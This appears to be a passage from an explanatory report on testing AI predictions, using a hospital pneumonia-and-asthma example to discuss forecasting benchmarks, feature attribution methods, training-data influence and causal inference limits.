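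Lu also had the models write a script in which two famous forecasters discuss the question on the day the answer becomes known. The news summaries were the same, but the Brier score of OpenAI's o3 worsened from 0.135 to 0.199 on the main set of 334 questions. The two Claude models became underconfident, giving a probability of about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. These models are now out of date, but the effect of the prompt is still a good reason to test a system with the exact wording the hospital will use, and to test it again if anyone edits that wording.

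### AI systems against expert forecasters

Lu's headline comparison with human experts shows how such records can mislead. It makes the experts look far more accurate than o3 by comparing their median Brier score, 0.0225, with o3's average over questions, 0.1352. The median is the squared error on the experts' middle question. Their average was 0.1573, on 157 of the questions. Since o3 answered a larger set, even the two averages don't establish who was better.

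A median is a poor summary here because it leaves out the large misses. If a system gave each of 1,000 patients an 8% risk of death, its median squared error would be 0.0064 whether 80 of them died or 480.

Metaculus runs a more careful comparison between AI systems, or bots, and professional forecasters with strong records, whom it calls Pros. It hides the Pros' predictions from the bots so that the bots can't copy them. In the January to April 2026 round, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions. The table shows how a team of the best bots has scored against the Pros. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means that the Pros did better.

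| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant lead for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports these figures. The summer gap has a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would differ by at least this much in more than nine contests out of ten. There is therefore no evidence that the Pros are still ahead as a team, though this doesn't prove the two teams are equal. Four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the near-tie applies only to the best systems, and a buyer can't assume it for any other.

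The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In 2024 the superforecasters clearly beat the best language model. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from them. The p-value for the difference was 0.41 for the top system, Cassi AI's, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. On questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, a first for any named system.

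The human forecasts in this comparison still date from 2024. The AI systems answer newer questions, and the benchmark adjusts the scores for difficulty, but the Institute itself says this adjustment grows less reliable over time. *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's code, reports that the superforecasters' overall score gives 57 market questions, as a group, the same weight as 521 questions generated from databases, so half of the score depends on 57 outcomes.

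Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are sound. The superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates, although their method normally includes discussion and updating. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one of them as saying that if enough systems enter every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human score by chance. The humans also have an advantage. As a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out, the benchmark compares a single AI system with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than most of its members.

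Good Judgment also asks whether the systems are forecasting or just repeating market prices. The forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* compared leading methods with a simple baseline that used the crowd's estimate or past frequencies, without a language model. Only the paper's own method significantly beat the baseline. A system can get good numbers by copying good market prices, but there is no market price for a prediction about the woman with asthma, so a hospital would need the system's record on questions without one.

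Tests on past events have a further weakness, because search results may reveal the answer. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes one system that scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111 on already settled questions. Leaks appeared in 1.65% of search results. Its test on live questions covered only 64 markets, too few to distinguish its performance from the market consensus. The review concluded that nobody had yet tested the claims of parity rigorously enough to rule out leaks or luck.

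Some later evidence is free of the leaks. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, an open contest in forecasting future events, for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI firms, compares such placings to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head tests. These placings and the two close seasons against the Pros make it likely that the best systems now roughly match top human forecasters on short-term questions with public answers, but the evidence that the systems are better is much weaker.

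A doctor who wants to know what will happen if she sends a patient to an ordinary ward is asking a conditional question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions in about late 2025, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts interviewed for the piece expected this skill to improve gradually, and thought that AI systems were still worse at it than top superforecasters. A good score on predicting next month's elections is therefore no substitute for a track record on conditional questions.

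### Whether a good record is enough

Suppose, though, that a system has an excellent record on exactly the kind of question the hospital asks. The philosopher Juan Durán holds that if a process is reliable enough, people are justified in believing its output, whether or not that output comes with reasons.

Medicine often works this way. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) points out that doctors and patients have trusted paracetamol for decades because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them, although nobody fully understands how the drug relieves pain.

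Philosophers who also want reasons reply with two imaginary systems. System A is right 99% of the time and gives no reasons. System B is right 80% of the time and gives an argument for each answer. When the two disagree, it seems right to go with A unless B's argument contains a fact that shows A is wrong in this case. A's 99% is an average that includes such cases. Suppose a doctor reads in B's argument that the blood test in the file belongs to another patient. If she checks and finds that this is true, she should drop A's answer.

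This is correct, but the argument has to be very good. Take yes-or-no questions, and assume that the systems make their mistakes independently. Only A is right in 0.99 × 0.20 = 19.8% of all cases, and only B in 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.8%, so when they disagree, A is right about 96% of the time. Suppose a doctor accepts 95% of B's arguments when B is right and 10% when B is wrong. Even when she accepts B's argument, A is right 72% of the time. Following B is the better choice only if she accepts less than about 4% of its arguments when it is wrong. She can meet that standard when B points to a misfiled blood test, because she can look at the label, but probably not when B offers a fluent paragraph about airways.

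The defenders of reasons admit that people fall for bad arguments. They answer that a system can be both reliable and able to give reasons, and that people are better at finding mistakes in someone else's argument than at producing a sound one themselves. They also point to parole hearings, where even very high reliability doesn't seem to be enough. A psychiatrist may be extremely good at predicting who will reoffend, but a prisoner who is denied parole will still want to know what makes her dangerous. Durán's position concerns whether the board may believe the prediction. Even if it is right about that, the board may still owe her an explanation.

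Babic and colleagues argue that people can trust a model they don't understand if it is reliable and its use is morally justified, which requires an acceptable ethical case for how it distributes expected benefits and harms. In one of their examples, a model predicts when patients will die, and explaining the calculation to a patient wouldn't settle whether anyone should tell her the result. In another, a queue for donated kidneys puts 50 older White patients in poor health ahead of 50 younger Black patients in good health, which would be very hard to defend however well the system predicted survival.

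They don't ask for such a justification for every prediction. A trading program that makes thousands of predictions doesn't need one for each, but a patient competing for a scarce organ has a strong claim to one, and people in less serious cases might get one on request. They also want humans to write the justifications, because the facts a machine can collect don't determine which moral principle should come first. The defenders of system B would instead let a second AI model write them.

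Their requirement applies to what people do with a prediction, so it can't make 8% a better estimate. It could stop the hospital from withholding intensive care, but only if somebody knows how many asthmatics would die under each kind of care, and the 8% model's record doesn't contain those figures. The model reliably predicts how many asthmatics die under the hospital's present policy, and Durán's argument justifies believing it only on that question.

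Some questions never produce a track record, including counterfactual ones and some forecasts about the distant future. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes an AI system that gave a 7% chance that the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system's answer included the caveat that the country doesn't routinely count colds, so a halving might be impossible to verify even if it happened.

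For a distant outcome that people will eventually observe, a tester can score the same system on similar questions with deadlines of one month, six months and a year, and see how fast its accuracy falls. Extending that curve to 2040 is a guess, and it can never be checked if nobody can measure the outcome. Neither Durán's argument nor the demand for reliability from Babic and colleagues then has a direct record to draw on. The case for reasons is strongest here, because a reader can still examine them. The 7% prediction, for example, came with the claim that 50 years of work on cold vaccines had failed, and anyone can check that claim today.

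## Testing correlational support: influential features and similar past cases

The facts an AI system attaches to a prediction are usually either scores for the inputs that mattered most or similar past cases. A hospital's screen might show "asthma: −0.7 points, intensive care: −4.4 points" or "of 800 earlier patients like her, 40 died". A doctor could read "asthma: −0.7" as a claim about the hospital's patients, which can be tested by counting patients, or about the program's output, which can be tested by experimenting on the program.

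### Scoring the inputs

Suppose the hospital replaces the asthma-only model with one that also takes the kind of care as an input. The new model returns the death rates from the records. These are 5% for asthmatics in intensive care and 20% for asthmatics on ordinary wards, and 4% in intensive care and 12% on ordinary wards for other patients. For a woman with asthma who is in intensive care, the model predicts 5%, which is below the overall death rate of 10.16%. An attribution divides this difference between her asthma and her care.

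Gradient methods use the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. Integrated Gradients, a popular refinement, starts from a baseline input x′ (often all zeros), moves in a straight line to the actual case x, and adds up the gradients along the way:

score of feature j = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Gradients suit inputs such as blood pressure better than yes-or-no inputs such as asthma. LIME works with either. It makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, fits a linear formula to the results, and uses the formula's coefficients as the scores. Babic and colleagues object that this formula describes the model only near one case, because a straight line can touch a curve at one point without following it elsewhere. Two loan applicants can therefore get different coefficients from the same model.

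Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint cost or gain among the people involved. Babic and colleagues give the example of Alice and Bob, who share a $20 taxi. If Alice calls it, the fare starts at $10 and Bob adds $10. If Bob calls it, the fare starts at $15 and Alice adds $5. Alice's Shapley value is the average of $10 and $5, which is $7.50, and Bob's is $12.50.

For a model, the features replace the passengers. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the formula:

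φᵢ = (1/M!) × Σ over all orders R of [v(Sᴿ ∪ {i}) − v(Sᴿ)]

M is the number of features, and M! is the number of orders in which they can become known. Sᴿ is the set of features that come before feature i in the order R, and v(S) is the model's average output when only the features in S are known. With two features there are two orders, so:

φ(asthma) = ½ [v(asthma) − v(nothing)] + ½ [v(both) − v(care)]

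### Filling in the missing features

The model can't run without an entry for care, so to work out v(asthma) somebody has to decide what to put there. Conditional filling takes the missing entry from past patients who share the known features. Independent filling takes it from all past patients, 26% of whom were in intensive care, whether or not they had asthma. The two give different averages:

| Known features | Conditional filling | Independent filling |
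|---|---|---|
| None | 10.16% | 0.1 × 16.1% + 0.9 × 9.92% = 10.54% |
| Asthma | 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8% | 0.26 × 5% + 0.74 × 20% = 16.1% |
| Intensive care | (800 × 5% + 1,800 × 4%) / 2,600 = 4.31% | 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 4% = 4.1% |
| Both | 5% | 5% |

The 9.92% is the average for patients without asthma (0.26 × 4% + 0.74 × 12%). Putting these figures into the formula gives the scores in percentage points.

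With conditional filling:

- asthma: ½ (8 − 10.16) + ½ (5 − 4.31) = −1.08 + 0.35 = **−0.73**
- care: ½ (4.31 − 10.16) + ½ (5 − 8) = −2.93 − 1.50 = **−4.43**

With independent filling:

- asthma: ½ (16.1 − 10.54) + ½ (5 − 4.1) = 2.78 + 0.45 = **+3.23**
- care: ½ (4.1 − 10.54) + ½ (5 − 16.1) = −3.22 − 5.55 = **−8.77**

Both methods are standard, and both pairs of scores lead from their baseline to the same 5%, but asthma lowers the prediction under conditional filling and raises it under independent filling. Conditional filling reflects the fact that a patient with asthma is likely to be in intensive care, so asthma's score includes part of the effect of that care. Independent filling ignores this link and treats 74% of asthmatics as if they were on ordinary wards, when the real figure is 20%.

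*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey, defines a method similar to independent filling that takes all the missing entries together from one past patient. With this method, the baseline is 10.16% and the scores are +3.42 and −8.58. The survey concludes that every such method depends on choices of this kind, and that anyone who publishes the scores should also publish the choices.

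Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between independent and conditional filling depends on the question. They call independent filling "interventional" because it sets the program's inputs from outside, although nobody intervenes on a patient. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and changed each applicant's highest-scoring features to the average value. The predicted risk fell much faster when the scores came from independent filling. In another, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional filling found more of the 40 because it spreads the scores over genes that vary together, including genes the model had ignored.

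That spreading is a fault if the question is about the model. Chen and colleagues also trained a model to predict deaths without using body mass index, and conditional filling still gave body mass index a score. Similarly, conditional filling gives care a score of −0.25 points in the hospital's old model, whose only input was asthma.

Independent filling runs the model on combinations of features that rarely or never occur, which *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes as an out-of-distribution problem. A third version, causal Shapley values, needs a causal graph of the features, according to *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023), and a hospital that can defend such a graph already has much of a causal model.

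### Similar cases and influential cases

Pointing to past cases raises the same problem, because somebody has to choose what counts as similar. If the system matches the woman on both asthma and care, it finds 800 patients, of whom 5% died. Matching on asthma alone gives 1,000 patients and a death rate of 8%, and matching on care alone gives 2,600 patients and a death rate of 4.31%. All three results are correct, and the death rates are the same averages that conditional filling used.

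A nearest-neighbour model makes its prediction from the most similar cases, so listing them accurately describes how it made the prediction. Most other models don't work this way. If a separate search finds similar patients after the model has made its prediction, the list may be useful evidence about the woman's risk, but it doesn't show that those patients affected the model.

The influence of a past case is how much the prediction would change if the model had been trained without it. The two-input model stores a death rate of 40/800 = 5% for asthmatics in intensive care. Removing one of the patients who died would lower the rate to 39/799 = 4.88%, a change of 0.12 percentage points, while removing one of the survivors would raise it to 40/799 = 5.006%, a change of 0.006 points. The two patients are equally similar to the woman, but the one who died has about 19 times the influence of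 the survivor.

Retraining a large model once for every training example would cost far too much, so researchers estimate the effect with influence functions. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the usual formula for the influence of a training example z on the model's loss (its error) on a query z′:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ, z)

Here θ is the model's trained weights, and ∇L(θ, z) is the direction of weight change that most increases the loss on z. H, the Hessian, describes how the total training loss curves around those weights. Roughly, the score is high if learning from z moved the weights in a direction that also helps with z′. The formula assumes that training reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. H is also so large that practical methods only approximate it.

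### Checking new patients and other hospitals

The tester checks the claim about patients by comparing the recorded death rates (8% with asthma, 10.4% without) with the rates among patients who arrived after the training data ended. With 1,000 new asthmatics and 9,000 others, chance commonly moves the 2.4-point gap by about 0.9 points either way. With 100 asthmatics and 900 others, it moves the gap by about 2.9 points, so a study that small could easily miss a real association.

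An association that holds at one hospital can reverse at another. Suppose a second hospital has the same four death rates but sends only 64% of its asthmatics to intensive care. Asthmatics then die as often as other patients there (0.64 × 5% + 0.36 × 20% = 10.4%). If the hospital sends a smaller share, asthma is associated with a higher risk of death. The tester therefore has to repeat the count at each site, and should break it down by any treatment that differs between sites.

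### Changing, deleting and retraining

The next test is to change one input and run the program again, which shows directly what that change does to the output. If the woman's entry for asthma changes from "yes" to "no", the two-input model's output falls from 5% to 4%, so in her case asthma raised the output by 1 point. If the entry for care changes to "ordinary", the output rises to 20%. Conditional filling gave asthma the wrong sign for predicting the effect of changing it. Independent filling gave the right sign but a size of 3.23 rather than 1, because a Shapley value averages over several starting points.

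When an input has hundreds of features, such as the words of a long text, testers usually delete them in order of score, highest first. If the scores are right, the output should change faster than it does with random deletion. In an insertion test, testers start from a blank input and put the highest-scoring features back first.

Deleting part of an input also requires putting something in its place, and the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data. A sentence with half its words missing may change the output just because it is garbled. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore counts an attribution as faithful only if its scores predict how altering the input changes the output, and the model's training covered inputs altered in that way.

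The tester can avoid garbled inputs by removing the feature from all the training data, training a new model and comparing its accuracy with the original's. In the example, a model trained without asthma has a Brier score of 0.09007, slightly worse than the two-input model's 0.08994. A model trained without care scores 0.09123, so care provides most of the useful information.

Removing a feature and retraining produces a different model, so it can't show what the original model relied on. If the records contained the kind of care twice, as a ward name and as a billing code, removing either column and retraining would not reduce accuracy, even if the original model had depended entirely on the billing code.

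Testers can also retrain a model without particular cases. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 models, each trained on a different half of the data. It adds up the influence scores of the cases in each half to predict how well that model will do on a query, and checks whether the predicted ranking of the 100 models matches the real one. Testing cases in groups is useful because removing one of many near-identical cases may change nothing.

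### Random weights and planted shortcuts

A test that needs less computation replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers and computes the scores again. If the scores describe what the model learned, they should change. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced this test for image models and found that some popular methods highlighted nearly the same parts of a picture after the randomisation, with results similar to those of a program that only traces edges.

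The test applies only to claims about the model. The count "80 of 1,000 asthmatics died" describes the data, so it should stay the same when the weights change. The test is also easy to pass. Conditional and independent filling would both pass, because scrambling the four stored death rates would change the scores each one gives, but they would still disagree about asthma.

In a planted-shortcut test, the tester adds a misleading clue to the training data and checks whether the attribution highlights it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a small patch to some training pictures of dogs, and later put the same patch on pictures of ships. As the patch became more common in training, the model misclassified more patched ships as dogs, and the attribution increasingly highlighted the patch.

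The tester should first confirm that the model uses the clue, which the mistaken ships show here. Otherwise, a low score for the patch could mean either that the method failed or that the model ignored the patch. A success shows only that the method can find a clue of this kind. A visible patch in one place is much easier to recognise than a hospital's admission policy spread over dozens of entries in a patient's record.

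### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what attribution scores can reveal when the method is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

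Suppose someone wants to use the scores to decide which of two ways a model behaves near a case, for example whether its output rises or falls as a feature increases. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all the models that behave one way, that she recognises this behaviour. Specificity is the same for the other way. The theorem says that for any rule she applies to the scores:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

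A coin toss gets 50% on both, so no rule has better guaranteed performance than guessing.

For example, suppose a model's only input is breathing rate. It predicts a 6% risk at the baseline of 16 breaths a minute, and 12% for a patient who takes 30. Completeness fixes the score for breathing rate at +6 points, whether the model's output is still rising at 30 breaths or peaked at 25 and is now falling.

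The theorem has two main assumptions. The feature must vary continuously around the case, with a baseline that includes values outside the neighbourhood in question. The family of possible models must be flexible enough to behave in any way near the case and to follow straight-line pieces elsewhere, which neural networks of reasonable size can do. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to features with many separate values. The theorem doesn't cover the two-input pneumonia model because its inputs are yes-or-no. That model's change of sign comes from how the missing features are filled in.

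The theorem applies to Shapley values because they have the two properties. Sarpong and Commey therefore misread it when they describe it as proof that no attribution method can have a small set of desirable properties at once.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so these methods might do better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

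Some methods still work despite the theorem. Complete and linear methods recover the behaviour of a linear model, and a plain gradient reliably describes very small changes. Running the model many times on altered inputs also works if its output can't change too abruptly. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a 5% change in ten features can move the output by more than 1%. The test would detect a real effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The two-input model has only four possible inputs, so four runs show its output for every input.

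*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. Scoring those features as a group can avoid this failure.

### Recent results for language models

Each word a language model generates becomes an input for the next one, so a further choice is whether to score the generated words along with the prompt. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) applied Integrated Gradients to a model's answers to 120 questions. The words the model had already generated received 29% of the total score, the question received 25%, and most of the rest went to formatting marks. Someone could wrongly conclude that the question hardly mattered. When Nguyen held the generated words fixed and scored only the prompt, about half of the top five prompt words changed.

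Integrated Gradients wasn't complete on this model, because the model switches between internal components as its input changes. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues therefore doesn't cover this case. Even so, the ranking beat random orderings for 91% of the words tested by deletion and 78% of those tested by insertion. Beating a random order is a modest result, but it shows the scores contained some information about this model.

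*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) ran deletion tests on 100 cases with a small language model. LIME and two versions of Shapley values consistently did better than both random scores and a method that removes one word at a time. In one task, deleting the words the best method marked as important lowered the probability of the model's choice by 0.664. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested Shapley values on features inside a model. The values correlated weakly (0.26 to 0.28) with the size of the effect of changing a feature, and did not correlate significantly with the direction of the effect.

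Training-data attribution has had a more direct test. Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model on a full dataset and another on the same data without the sentences containing a chosen grammatical pattern. For words such as "anymore", which need a negation, accuracy fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For questions that only the first model got right, they then checked how many of the ten most influential sentences contained the pattern.

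| What the model had learned | Best share of the top ten containing it |
|---|---|
| "There are few", but not "there are all" | 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words that need a negation | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts such as capital cities | 35% |

Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". But a keyword search found the "himself" sentences with 100% precision.

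Facts were harder to trace. Removing the sentences that linked the two names in a fact lowered the models' accuracy by only 3 to 4 points. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the most influential sentences mentioned only one of the names, such as Paris but not France. So there may be no short list of sentences from which a model learned a given fact. The models were small and each was trained only once, and influence scores can change between training runs.

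*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison, found that influence methods often confuse style with content. It hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones and tested how well each method ranked the unsafe ones first, with 1 as a perfect score. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, a simple measure of similarity between the model's internal representations scored 0.989, and LESS, which uses gradients, scored 0.627. When the harmless data also included safe refusals of similar requests, the scores fell to 0.585 and 0.372. WildGuard, a classifier built to detect unsafe text, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817.

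Jiao and colleagues also report that influence methods beat simple searches at tracing facts, once the training texts had been altered so that matching words no longer revealed the answer. On the small Pythia model, gradient similarity found 49% of the supporting texts, against 38% for the similarity measure. On Llama 3.1, however, the figures were 62.6% and 62.5%, so the extra computation improved the result by only 0.1 percentage points.

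In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine language models on 3,537 encyclopaedia articles, invented so that the source of each fact was known, and asked about the contents. The collection also contained decoys on the same topics with the answers removed or altered. Their ranking program put a correct source in its top ten for 52.2% of answers, compared with 37.3% for the best ordinary search. The program learns from examples of answers matched to sources, so it identifies documents that support an answer but doesn't measure how the answer would change without them.

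Retraining can test influence scores, but it takes a lot of compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used 270 retrained models to check the scores for one language model with only 67 million parameters. Even this check doesn't establish that the scores predict how large an effect removing a sentence would have.

### What a passed test permits a user to say

Each test supports a specific statement and leaves a stronger one unsupported. For the woman in intensive care, the statements might be:

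| Test passed | A user may say | A user may not yet say |
|---|---|---|
| The counts hold for new patients | "Patients with asthma die less often at this hospital" | "They die less often at other hospitals" |
| Changing the entry changes the output | "The program would give 4% if her record said she had no asthma" | "Asthma adds 1 point to her real risk" |
| Retraining without a feature lowers accuracy | "The kind of care adds information that asthma doesn't" | "The model in use relies on it" |
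| Random weights change the scores | "The scores depend on what the model learned" | "The scores are right" |
| The method finds a planted shortcut | "The method can find a shortcut like this one" | "The model uses no other shortcuts" |
| Retraining without certain cases changes the output | "Together, these cases moved the prediction" | "What happened to them is a good guide to what will happen to her" |

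Even if a system passed all six tests, the doctor would not be justified in saying that treating the woman in an ordinary ward would raise her risk to 20%. The program returns 20% when someone changes the entry for care, but none of these tests examines why the doctors sent some asthmatics to ordinary wards.

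## Testing a causal model of the events predicted

A causal model includes an assumption about how the doctors chose the 200 asthmatics they sent to ordinary wards. Stating that assumption openly lets a tester challenge it.

Aristotle distinguished inferences that are merely reliable from those that also give a cause. Eelink, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why*, retell his example. Celestial bodies that don't twinkle are nearby, and the planets don't twinkle, so the planets are nearby. The argument is sound, but it doesn't explain why the planets are nearby. Their nearness is why they don't twinkle. Photographing a star from orbit also removes the twinkling, but doesn't change the star's distance. Eelink and colleagues argue that predicting the effect of an intervention requires knowing the cause.

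### A structural causal model of the patients

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define a structural causal model by four parts: the variables of interest, background variables from outside the model, a function for each variable of interest, and a probability distribution over the background variables. The functions are the model's mechanisms. For the pneumonia patients they are:

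- asthma = f₁(u₁)
- care = f₂(asthma, u₂)
- death = f₃(asthma, care, u₃)

Here u₂ is everything besides asthma that affects the doctors' choice of ward, and u₃ is everything besides asthma and care that affects survival. The graph has an arrow into each variable from every variable in its function:

```
asthma ─────→ care
     \        /
      ↘      ↙
       death
```

The intervention do(care = ordinary) deletes the second function, writes "care = ordinary" in its place and leaves the other two alone. The risk for asthmatics is then the share of them who would die with that setting. The hospital has seen this outcome only for the 200 who actually went to ordinary wards. They can stand in for all 1,000 if u₂ and u₃ are independent, which means that among asthmatics the doctors assigned care as if by lottery. In that case, the risk is 20% rather than the overall 8%:

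P(death | do(care = ordinary), asthma) = P(death | care = ordinary, asthma) = 40/200 = 20%

To get the risk for all patients, the analyst averages over asthma, a step known as adjustment:

P(death | do(care = ordinary)) = 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 12% = 12.8%

The raw death rate on the ordinary wards is lower, at 12.2%, because asthmatics make up 10% of all patients but only 2.7% of those on the wards.

### If the sicker patients went to intensive care

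Doctors don't assign care at random. Suppose they sent asthmatics to intensive care more often when they judged the pneumonia severe, but never recorded those judgments.

| Asthmatics | Intensive care | Ordinary ward |
|---|---|---|
| Mild pneumonia | 8 of 400 died (2%) | 24 of 160 died (15%) |
| Severe pneumonia | 32 of 400 died (8%) | 16 of 40 died (40%) |
| All | 40 of 800 died (5%) | 40 of 200 died (20%) |

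The bottom row matches the hospital's records. But 56% of the asthmatics have mild pneumonia and 44% have severe, so if all of them went to ordinary wards, 0.56 × 15% + 0.44 × 40% = 26% would die. The 20% figure underestimates this because the ward patients were mostly mild cases. Severity is a confounder, meaning that it affects both the care patients receive and whether they die.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, work out how far such an error could go if nobody knows anything about the doctors' choices. Let q be the unknown death rate that the 800 asthmatics in intensive care would have had on ordinary wards. Then:

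risk under do(care = ordinary) = 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × q

Since q can be anything from 0 to 100%, the risk lies between 4% and 84%. By the same reasoning, the risk under do(care = intensive) lies between 4% and 24%. These ranges overlap, so without some assumption about how the doctors chose, we can't even conclude from the records that intensive care saves lives.

### Would she have died on an ordinary ward?

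Suppose an asthmatic survives intensive care and asks whether she would have died in an ordinary ward. This is a counterfactual question, and it cannot be fully answered even if the doctors assigned patients to intensive or ordinary care at random.

Take 100 asthmatics like her. In intensive care 5 would die and 95 would survive, and on ordinary wards 20 would die. Nobody knows whether the 5 are among the 20. If they are, intensive care saves 15 of its 95 survivors, or 15.8%. If they aren't, perhaps because they would die of infections from a ventilator, then all 20 are among the 95 survivors, which makes 21.1%. Tian and Pearl prove that limits of this kind are as narrow as the data allow:

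(0.95 − 0.80) / 0.95 = 15.8% ≤ her chance ≤ 0.20 / 0.95 = 21.1%

A perfect trial with millions of patients would confirm the 5% and the 20%, but no patient in it would receive both kinds of care, so the range would stay as wide. It narrows to a single value, 15.8%, only if we assume that intensive care never kills anyone who would have lived on an ordinary ward. Hidden severity moves the whole range. With the figures in the table, 220 of the 800 patients in intensive care would have died on ordinary wards, so her chance lies between 180/760 = 23.7% and 220/760 = 28.9%.

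*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) calls patients "responders" if they would live with a treatment and die without it. If we use only the hospital's records and assume nothing about how the doctors chose who received intensive care, the share of responders to it among the asthmatics could be anywhere from 0 to 80%.

Sometimes a range is enough. If an asthmatic died on an ordinary ward and her family sues, they need to know whether intensive care would probably have saved her. Of the 20 in 100 who die on ordinary wards, at least 15 would have lived in intensive care, so the chance is at least 75%. Tian and Pearl report that courts have often held a defendant responsible when the exposed group's risk was more than twice the other group's, and here it is four times as high. They consider the courts' rule conservative as long as there is no confounding, but the hospital's lawyers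 would dispute that condition.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

An action can even have the opposite effect from the one that observed outcomes suggest. In a made-up example by Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But only 25% of all patients would survive if everyone took the drug, compared with 40% if nobody did. The drug helps the quarter of patients who have a natural resistance to the disease and harms the rest. Doctors usually prescribe it to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant patients develop. Of the patients who went without the drug and survived, about 90% would have died if they had taken it.

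Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this gap between the rungs of Pearl's hierarchy is normal. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of one rung leaves some questions on higher rungs unanswered. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. The step from association to intervention has no exceptions, since for every model, another produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention.

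One of their examples has two such models, which no quantity of records could distinguish. In the records of both, half of the patients receive a treatment, and half of the treated and half of the untreated recover. The treatment does nothing in one model, but in the other it would help some patients who never get it in practice, and giving it to everyone would raise recovery from 50% to 75%.

A network trained on ten million records from the hospital would face the same limit. It could learn the 20% death rate of asthmatics on ordinary wards precisely, but if nobody recorded severity, it couldn't learn from those records whether 20% or 26% is the right answer for do(care = ordinary). *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) reaches a related result about separating patients' physiology from the care process in health records. Where the records don't determine how outcomes depend on the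 underlying physiology at each hospital, they don't determine the physiology's causal effect either. A language model's position is somewhat different because its training text includes reports of trials, but relying on those trials still requires a reason to think they apply to this hospital.

Causal inference is still possible under the theorem, but Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) write in *Causal Inference* that it needs assumptions beyond those of associational analysis. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that a graph can supply these assumptions. The 20% came from records and the assumption of an as-if lottery, which together make it identifiable, meaning that they allow only one value. Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove another version of the theorem in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, in which causal inference without substantive assumptions succeeds only for a "meager"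 (mathematically negligible) set of models.

### Tests that could refute the model

*The Foundations of Causal Inference* (Pearl, 2010) presents a general method for defining, estimating and testing causal claims. A tester can start with easy checks on existing records and end with an experiment.

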